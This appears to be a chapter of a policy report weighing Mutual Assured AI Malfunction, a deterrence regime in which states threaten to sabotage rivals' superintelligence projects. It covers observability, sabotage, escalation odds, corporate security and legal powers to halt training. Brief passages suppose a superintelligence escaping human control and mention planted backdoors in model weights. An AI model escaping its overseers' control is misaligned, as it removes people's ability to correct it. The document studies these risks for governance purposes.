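Jason Ross Arnold, who proposed classifying high-risk models as state secrets, made the main case against this premise in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that the most visible signs of progress, such as chips and data centers, are unreliable because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than its American competitors and surprised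 senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Arnold also thinks progress could come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to decide what to do. The work takes place at many companies, some with several sites, and a government might spread false information to make its program look less advanced. Spying itself could cause a crisis, since an agency that monitors a rival's progress can also steal the research.

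A state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. False alarms could easily outnumber missed bids, even with good intelligence. For example, if 10 of 200 large AI projects were bids for dominance, and spies identified 9 of them but also flagged one in ten of the 190 harmless projects, 19 of their 28 alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence about rival projects would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM, and they expect inspections to improve it. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make rival projects easier to see. But a false alarm is much more dangerous when a government has promised to respond with sabotage.

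It is also hard to decide what the spies should look for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, compares the proposal with criteria from deterrence research. The criteria require a red line that a rival must cross to get what it wants, and that others can monitor and explain clearly. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

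Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly because of its red line. If the line is fully automated AI research, a rival that crosses it may already be very close to superintelligence, which leaves little time to respond. A government can also approach the line gradually by automating a little more of the research each month, and no single month's change would seem worth a war.

Drawing the line earlier, at models that can automate research, could cover ordinary commercial products, because a model that is very good at programming is probably also useful for building AI. A foreign intelligence agency would also have to judge from a distance whether a new model crosses the line. Even the model's developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, and they often improve it after the main training is over.

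Hendrycks and Khoja expect that getting from recursion to superintelligence will take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but the possibility still restrains Russia.

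Those examples better support being vague about the response than about what counts as an offense. An attack that blacks out a country is obvious to everyone, but two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a company had fully automated its research, particularly if a few people still approved the results.

Hendrycks and Khoja would clarify the line through continuing talks and inspections that states demand under threat of sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular because a state would need a believable threat to get the inspections, but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be closer to blackmail than to denial.

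Abecassis prefers an earlier and more visible line, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Chip factories and large data centers are much easier to detect than a change in how a company does research. But these limits would also delay harmless uses of advanced AI, so states would give up some of its benefits.

### Rivals could disable the project

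Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy to sabotage. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are hard to build underground because of their size and heat. Security at most developers is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on its next model.

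Critics mostly accept that sabotage could do damage but question whether it could stop a determined state. Abecassis points out that developers closely monitor a model's performance during training and, if they notice interference, can return to a copy saved before it began. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI hardware is spread among several organizations and varies in design, which makes it harder to disable all at once.

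Abecassis has also watched people play the American and Chinese governments in exercises about the race to superintelligence. The two sides often sabotaged each other, but he had yet to see even unrestricted cyberwarfare or missile strikes stop AI development. These exercises are weak evidence because their results depend on how effective the designers assume sabotage to be.

In a 2025 commentary, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney is more optimistic about sabotage because he thinks that computing power is still concentrated enough to be vulnerable, and that a rival might only need to make the United States distrust its own models. An army that suspects someone has tampered with its AI may be reluctant to use it in battle.

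The size of the prize makes denial especially difficult. As in the earlier formula for theft, an attempt that brings no other punishment pays only if

(1 − q)B > K

where B is now the value of superintelligence, K the cost of trying to build it and q the chance that sabotage stops the project.

Suppose a government believes that superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion to it and that trying to build it would cost $500 billion. Its rivals would have to stop the project at least 95 percent of the time to make the attempt unprofitable. If they could stop it only 80 percent of the time, the attempt would still bring an average gain of $1.5 trillion. To deter it, they would have to threaten an additional penalty of about that size, which probably means war or something close to it.

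Abecassis raises the same concern without the numbers. If sabotage only delays a project, the states making the threat will need to add punishment, and deterrence by punishment is usually more likely to escalate. He also notes, in MAIM's favor, that governments often dislike risk, which the formula leaves out. A leader might therefore decline a gamble that pays on average but has an 80 percent chance of losing $500 billion.

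Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence altogether. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If its rivals object mostly to recursion, the state may choose a slower and safer method. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but in making it they concede that malfunction is not assured, despite the name.

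### They would dare to

A state that could sabotage a rival might not do so for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. A missile strike would be more dangerous than a cyberattack because, as Delaney notes, the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range missile from China carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead until it landed.

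Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

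Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what is at stake. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also regard sabotage as self-defense, because they think a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war.

International law gives that argument little support. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so it would not justify force in self-defense. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a bomb, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Legal objections did not prevent that raid, and they might not prevent an attack on a data center. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran when the United States attacked its nuclear program. These cases show that states will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but not that they will do so when the target could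 retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The RAND commentary objected more broadly that MAIM would commit both sides to starting a war under ambiguous conditions. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could lead to an attack that nobody wants. A government that thinks its rival is about to attack has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows this.

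Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that a state that feared for its survival would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed steps and thresholds would make it less likely to overreact. This is a fair argument for discussing thresholds in advance, but it doesn't show that a government should also declare that it will sabotage its rivals. A declaration gives the government a reputation to protect and another reason to act when the evidence is poor.

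The lower steps on the escalation ladder are easier to believe because states already hack each other, and a military hacking unit needs no new doctrine to prepare attacks on foreign data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if projects grew resistant to hacking and other quiet sabotage. Missiles would then be the only credible way to stop them.

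### The threatened state would hold back

Even effective sabotage doesn't produce a stable standoff unless the victim responds by slowing down. It could instead retaliate, or rebuild and continue.

The RAND commentary observed that a government halting its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project a rival has destroyed. A threatened government may therefore see little reason to stop before it is attacked. The threat could encourage it to hurry, since reaching superintelligence first might let it prevent the attack.

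Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States doesn't have to accept the arrangement. It could fortify its data centers, hide the state of its research and promise massive retaliation against any saboteur. Harding's call for decisive force after the first attack on an American technology company would be one version of that promise. Wildeford and Delaney regard this strategy as risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Domestic politics could also hinder a compromise, because opponents would accuse a president who slowed AI development under a Chinese threat of giving in to blackmail.

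Delaney thinks the United States would nonetheless be somewhat more likely than not to back down. American voters don't seem to care much about achieving dominance through AI, but they would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. Washington could also say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns, which would be less humiliating.

If China sabotaged American AI projects while speeding up its own, the United States would probably retaliate. But Delaney expects that a China frightened enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own AI. Schelling argued that threats in general require assurance, since telling someone to stop or be shot works only if he believes he won't be shot once he stops. MAIM therefore needs a way to reassure states that they won't fall behind if they show restraint.

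Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could lead to such reassurance. States are rarely eager to accept inspections, but they might prefer them to a race in which each fears sabotage. Agreements to slow down also need enforcement, which the ability to disable a cheating project would provide. But each side would have to accept inspections from a government that is openly preparing to attack the sites it inspects.

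### An estimate of the chances

Delaney reduces the argument to three premises and gives his own probability for each. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China makes the threat.

He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting that, if the United States alone develops superintelligence, the Communist Party will fall or China will cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If such attacks happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

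Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about 25 percent. The table shows what happens when one of the inputs changes.

| Assumption | China expects to lose its power | China's attacks cause a long delay | The United States backs down | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| China is better informed | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| China is certain to expect it | 100% | 60% | 60% | 36% |
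| China is more afraid of war | 70% | 30% | 60% | 13% |
| China is certain to cause a long delay | 70% | 100% | 60% | 42% |
| The United States is readier to compromise | 70% | 60% | 80% | 34% |

Even complete certainty about one premise would leave the probability of MAIM at 42 percent or less. To put it above 50 percent, someone would need to be about 80 percent confident in each of the three premises.

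In practice, one input is unlikely to change alone. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, but he also notes that China will be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. If a firm American promise of retaliation reduced the chance of backing down from 60 to 40 percent, the result would fall to 17 percent. If the promise also made China more cautious and reduced the chance of an effective attack to 45 percent, the result would be 13 percent.

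Delaney's definitions also affect the estimate. Delaney counts the second premise as true only if attacks delay American AI. Taken literally, this excludes MAIM's greatest possible success, in which the United States never races because it expects sabotage, and China never has to attack. The 25 percent may therefore underestimate the chance that the threat would work. But a six-month delay is modest, and Delaney leaves open whether the standoff would then last for years. If it had an even chance of lasting, the probability of a durable MAIM would be about 13 percent.

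These are one researcher's judgments, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against. They are most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks China would never dare to strike and someone who thinks America would never back down could reach the same low number but want very different policies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls this kind of standoff a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, suggests that it may be the default but describes its likelihood and stability as quite uncertain.

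Whether governments should try to bring MAIM about depends on more than its low probability. Delaney compares a standoff that escalates to nuclear war, one that leads to a joint slowdown, and a race that the United States wins without Chinese interference. Which course seems best depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time from a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how someone values a future that America shares with China compared with one that America dominates. Someone might accept a serious risk of war to get a long delay if they think superintelligence will almost certainly escape human control without one, but not if they expect the safety problem to be manageable.

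### Whether any state has adopted MAIM

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have adopted MAIM. The United States and China spy on each other's AI companies and have the means to attack data centers, but neither has publicly said that it would sabotage a rival's AI project if it passed a specified threshold. A government could have made secret plans to do so, but a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Iran struck data centers in the Gulf as part of a war already under way, not to stop a bid for superintelligence.

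Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article promoting the idea, says only that MAIM will "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. The second description fits the evidence better, because AI projects are vulnerable but governments have not agreed on thresholds or accepted inspections.

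Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. In October, Rendall and colleagues likewise found that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. If so, neither government currently fears the other's progress enough to threaten sabotage, though a sudden advance by either side could change that.

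RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that don't require MAIM's threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other's progress and makes its own systems harder to disable. He admits that the promises would mean little at first because the two governments distrust each other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, and proposes preparing the country to withstand hostile uses of AI without trying to win the race or slow it down. Under both plans, states would protect their AI infrastructure, whereas MAIM needs it to remain vulnerable.

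## Threats of sabotage when the developer is a private company

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, but most of the advanced ones belong to companies that have good reasons to protect them. MAIM also relies on governments to restrain domestic developers, which a government can do only if it knows what they are training and has the power to stop them.

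### Closed to terrorists, open to great powers

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think publicly releasing weights that could help someone make a biological weapon may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing them, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

Most of the proposed measures are cheap. Companies would limit access to the weights to staff who need it, and watch for employees who might leak them for ideological reasons or under pressure from a foreign government. They would also close the blinds during internal presentations. A company could announce, truthfully or not, that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, so that a thief would hesitate to use the stolen copy. Governments would let companies vet job applicants more thoroughly and would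 tell the companies how foreign spies operate.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend security strong enough to keep out a superpower. They argue that achieving it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also argue that such security would make escalation under MAIM more likely.

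They advise against physical fortification for similar reasons. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. They model an agreement not to fortify on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

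A developer's security therefore has to fall within a middle range, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes as strong enough to keep AI from non-state actors but weak enough for countries to see and sabotage each other's projects. The paper treats whether projects will fall within this range as a research question, and nobody has measured how wide the range is.

On RAND's scale, the band seems to lie between SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders, and SL4, which should stop most state operations. Developers at roughly SL3 are near the bottom of the band, and the efforts to reach SL5 would put them above it if they succeed.

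The range of acceptable security may be narrow. A developer would have to keep out hackers from pariah states while leaving a way in for China's. North Korea is presumably one of those states, and its hackers wiped Sony's computers and robbed a central bank. The minimum security needed may also rise, because AI is making it easier for small groups to carry out attacks that once required a state.

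### Whether one building can meet both demands

Theft and sabotage require different kinds of access, so a defense against one does not always stop the other.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect of guarding the weights against terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Access to the files and a way to send them out | Makes it harder, as intended |
| Corrupting the weights or training data | The ability to change files | Makes it harder, because many of the same controls apply |
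| Forcing an employee to tamper with a training run | A vulnerable insider | Makes it harder, because the company monitors all its staff |
| Disabling the cooling or power | Access to building systems or a nearby power plant | Little |
| Missile strike | A missile that can reach the site | None |

Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with company security mainly when the sabotage is covert. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to use "well-placed or extorted insiders", but they also want companies to run programs to catch insiders. A company can't design such a program to catch employees working for terrorists but not those working for China.

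A developer could guard its files closely and leave its cooling and power exposed to sabotage. Terrorists who cut the power would cost the company money but would not obtain a weapon. However, an attack on a power plant is much more visible than a corrupted file and might black out the surrounding area. A state limited to such attacks would lose the mild, deniable options at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder.

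Sabotage may also have to succeed repeatedly, while theft needs to succeed only once. Suppose each operation by a great power has a 50 percent chance of success and each operation by a terrorist group has a 5 percent chance. Both can try four times in two years, and each successful act of sabotage delays the project by six months. The terrorists have about a 19 percent chance of stealing the weights at least once. The great power has a 94 percent chance of stealing them, but only a 6 percent chance of succeeding all four times and so stopping the project for the full two years. Security could therefore be too weak to keep terrorists out reliably, yet strong enough to prevent a great power from stopping the project for long.

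Physical vulnerability is easier to maintain than cyber vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, so a company that builds an ordinary one stays exposed without any special effort. It could have excellent cyber defenses and still follow the advice against burying data centers.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that this combination would leave rivals with only missile strikes to threaten. Developers might bring this about by using large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. MAIM could become unstable even if only one rival lost the ability to hack a project, or if hackers could still get in but not do enough damage. A state might then fire at a data center because it wrongly believed its opponent was training an advanced model there.

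Companies lose money when hackers get in, so they keep improving their cyber defenses, but they have little business reason to bury a data center. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for frontier developers to secure their whole development environment against attackers that include well-resourced states. If developers succeed, they will weaken the cyberattack options that make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) less likely to end in war.

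Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention a joint off-switch as a possible solution. Elsewhere they suggest that AI chips could stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorization, and could require separate permission for training. If the American and Chinese governments both had to authorize large training runs, either could stop one without breaking in. The company could then guard its weights as closely as it liked, and its existing models could keep serving customers. But hackers would have an obvious new target, and the company would have given a foreign government the power to halt its research.

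### What directors would owe shareholders

If the US government asked an AI company to leave its cooling system exposed so that China could be confident of disabling it, the company's directors would have to consider whether they could agree.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in good faith and in what they believe to be the company's interests. Courts there rarely punish directors for poor security. After Russian hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. Directors who knowingly left a security flaw unfixed would be in a weaker position than directors who had overlooked one, and would need to explain how doing so served the company.

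The company's directors might be able to justify leaving it vulnerable to sabotage. Suppose better defenses would save the company $1 billion a year in expected losses from sabotage, but would raise the yearly chance of a missile strike on its $50 billion campus from 1 to 4 percent. The extra risk would cost an average of $1.5 billion a year, so the company would be better off staying vulnerable. But directors have no good way to estimate the chance of a missile strike, and would have to rely on estimates from the government that was asking them to leave the company vulnerable.

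Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, have more freedom because the law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. They could more easily defend a decision to stay vulnerable to sabotage, but they would not have to make one, and they might reasonably conclude that the public benefits more from strong security.

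A law would largely settle the question, since directors may not knowingly break the law to make money for shareholders. The company could still demand compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but a court might rule that a company still owning and running its data center had lost too little to qualify.

A listed company would also struggle to hide a deliberate weakness from its investors. Some disclosure would help MAIM work, because a rival has to know that a project is vulnerable. But terrorists could also read the company's filings, and customers might move to a competitor.

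### Who is being deterred

A threat can change behavior only if its target can comply. If China threatened to sabotage American AI projects unless the United States slowed AI development, the president might want to comply but be unable to make every developer slow down.

Sabotage can succeed without anyone's compliance. In 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at a plant in occupied Norway where a private company, Norsk Hydro, made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. Production resumed within months, and the Allies later bombed the plant. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to make such raids unnecessary by persuading the other side to stop first, so it matters who can order a private developer to stop.

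Oscar Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances, about 25 percent, includes a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down after damaging attacks. It doesn't account for the possibility that a government that wanted to back down would fail to stop its developers. If the government had only a 70 percent chance of stopping them, the overall estimate would fall to about 18 percent.

A foreign state could threaten the company directly, as Iran did when it threatened 18 American companies by name. A developer that expected to lose a data center might slow down without an order from Washington. But it might also continue, because it expected the American military to protect it or feared that a rival would carry on and take its customers. A threat against one company does little to stop the others unless they all believe they could be attacked too.

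China may not distinguish between the company and the state. Patell and Guest, whose work on restraint is discussed below, cite research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they may see Washington's failure to stop a company as a refusal to do so.

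### Promising not to exploit a lead

A government could also reassure its rivals about what it would do with advanced AI, even if its companies kept building it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. This strategy, which the paper calls restraint, could make a rival less likely to start a war to prevent the United States from getting that power.

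One analysis models threats of sabotage as a game between two sides, called the United States and China here for clarity. The American government is either restrained or aggressive, and China doesn't know which. The United States first makes a commitment, and China then decides whether to attack. If China doesn't attack, the United States gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it to dominate China.

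Sunk costs, such as mobilizing troops, do not solve the problem. An aggressive government would pay them too, wait until it had overwhelming power, and then dominate China. A commitment works if breaking it carries a penalty at least as large as the gain from domination:

m ≥ D

Here m is the penalty and D is what an aggressive government would gain. Both kinds of government would then hold back, so China would not need to know which kind it faced.

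Suppose a war now would cost each side $2 trillion. Domination would be worth $5 trillion to an aggressive American government and would cost China $20 trillion. If the penalty for breaking the promise were $3 trillion, an aggressive government would gain $2 trillion by breaking it. China would then do better to attack if it thought the government was more than 10 percent likely to be aggressive, because a 10 percent chance of losing $20 trillion is an expected loss of $2 trillion, the same as the cost of war. If the penalty were $6 trillion, even an aggressive government would lose $1 trillion by breaking the promise, and China would have no reason to attack.

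Governments also change. Patell and Guest calculate that China will hold back only if

p ≤ c/H

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the cost of war and H the harm of being dominated. With the figures above, the limit is again 10 percent. Their formula assumes that a government that turned aggressive would break the promise, but a large enough penalty would restrain it too. The danger comes from a later government that values domination at, say, $8 trillion and would accept a $6 trillion penalty. The penalty therefore has to be large enough for the most aggressive government that China can imagine.

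It is hard to think of a penalty large enough to keep the United States from breaking a promise to China. American voters might not punish a president for it, and a country with overwhelming power would care less about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Most of these chips belong to companies, so the US government would have to buy them or persuade the owners to put them at risk. An aggressive US government might also try to take them back by force.

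The proposed legal tools are more modest. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, and tighten the rules that let a president delay telling its intelligence committees about covert operations. The Pentagon could stop limiting what it reports to Congress about its most secret weapons programs when the weapons come from AI. These measures would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition.

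These rules would bind officials but would not stop a company's training run. In one way, that makes restraint a better fit for private AI than MAIM, because a government can promise how its own armed forces will behave even if it can't control its developers. Another proposal is to write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that describe how AI models should behave. Companies would have to help because they write those documents, and even then training does not always make a model follow them.

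If a rival such as China mainly feared that an American company might build a superintelligence nobody could control, a promise by Washington to use it with restraint would offer little reassurance. The rival would want to know whether Washington could stop the company.

### Washington's power to stop a training run

The US government has limited powers to find out what developers are training. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) credits the June 2026 executive order on testing with laying the groundwork for a workable system but criticizes it for not making participation mandatory. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the unpublished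 framework covered.

The government has been more forceful about the use of finished models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the June order against foreign use of two Anthropic models, which relied on export controls, as further evidence that the regulatory system needs to be more stable. Barring a developer's foreign staff could slow a training run, but the company could continue with its American employees.

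A president might use emergency powers to order a developer to stop a training run. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the administration already relies on broad executive discretion in its approach to AI and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. But the courts might not uphold the order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A developer could cite that case and ask a judge to suspend the order, and a foreign government waiting for the United States to comply might act before the judge rules.

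In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a system like the one for aircraft, in which models must pass technical tests and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan, under which the evaluator could not block a release. But neither plan would reliably stop a developer from training a model and using it only inside the company, where an AI system would do AI research.

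*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November proposal, goes further and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The law would also let the government block risky training, and it would require a developer to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

| Task | Federal powers in early December 2026 | Amodei's proposals |
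|---|---|---|
| See what a company is training | Mostly voluntary testing and disclosure | Required risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators |
| Slow AI that builds AI | No general rule | A waiting period between models |
| Stop a risky training run | No clear power; emergency powers untested | Power to block it |
| Stop the use of a finished model | Export controls on foreign access | Power to block or reverse its release |

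The waiting period is the part most relevant to MAIM, because it would slow an intelligence recursion. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. If AI could build each new model in 60 days, a company could produce about six generations a year with no wait, about five with a 14-day wait, and about three with a 60-day wait.

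Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also postponed its next large training run. Parekh puts the delay at six weeks or more and notes that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may therefore tolerate some restraint, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a data center open to sabotage.

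Amodei did not design these powers to let officials yield to foreign threats. He opposes a pause in AI development, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A law that let officials block training for safety reasons might not let them block a safe project because China objected to it. Congress would have to decide whether officials could also stop a project because of a credible threat of sabotage.

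China would also have to see that the training had stopped. Evaluators inside Anthropic could tell American officials that it had, but Beijing might not believe those officials. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. In September, the White House took a smaller step, moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help Washington explain what a company was doing but would not prove that the explanation was true.

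The government also needs people who understand automated AI research. As part of a plan to improve that understanding, the Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. That is tiny compared with what developers spend, and it would be useful with or without MAIM.

Congress may take up such rules in 2027, after Democrats take control of both houses in January. Until it does, a rival has reason to doubt that the US government could comply with a demand to stop. In the worked case above, China attacks if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of being dominated. The possibility that a company carries on without the government's knowledge adds to that chance, even if every official is honest.

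### Chinese developers and their government

The leading Chinese developers are also mostly private companies, but their government has more ways to control them. The Communist Party has branches in many companies, and a 2017 law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. The state has also taken small stakes in some technology firms. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and got a board seat.

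The Chinese government can act quickly against a large company. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. An American president who wanted to stop a training run would probably have to defend the decision in court, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to overrule the country's leaders.

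Even with that power, Beijing may not know what a company is doing, and the company may not obey at first. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi went ahead with its New York listing although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days they removed its app from Chinese app stores, and they later fined it about $1.2 billion. A late punishment can make other companies more careful, but it wouldn't undo a training run that had already produced a dangerous model.

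China's formal rules on AI also focus on release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for certain services offered to the public, but exempt research that a company keeps to itself. Some Chinese companies reportedly train models on rented chips in other countries. Beijing couldn't turn off those machines itself, so it would have to order the company to stop. If a developer has already published its model's weights, it can't recall them even if ordered to.

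China could probably comply with an American demand to stop more easily than the United States could comply with a Chinese one. This difference could lead the two governments to misread each other. Beijing might assume that Washington could stop a company simply by telling it to, and Washington might treat every Chinese company's project as the work of the state.

Beijing's freedom to act also makes its promises harder to believe, because a government that can halt a project without a court's permission can restart it the same way. Patell and Guest's legal tools make it harder for an American president to break a promise, since Congress would have to know about it and could object. China has no independent legislature to do the same, so a Chinese promise to stop would depend more on inspections.

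### The five elements under MAIM

MAIM keeps less of the cyber division of labor than the other proposals do. Espionage is a partial exception, because states need it to monitor each other's projects. But the example escalation ladder in Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal puts theft of model weights on the same step as covert sabotage, one above ordinary spying.

| Element | MAIM |
|---|---|
| Owner defense | Changed: companies keep out terrorists and disloyal insiders but stay open to sabotage by great powers |
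| Voluntary state help | Changed: governments still share intelligence, but must also be able to inspect projects and order them to stop |
| State monopoly on retaliation | Kept, and extended to sabotage before any attack |
| Response threshold set by effects | Dropped: a state acts on what a project might achieve, before it does any damage |
| Tolerance of espionage | Kept for monitoring projects; changed for weights, whose theft counts as a form of sabotage |
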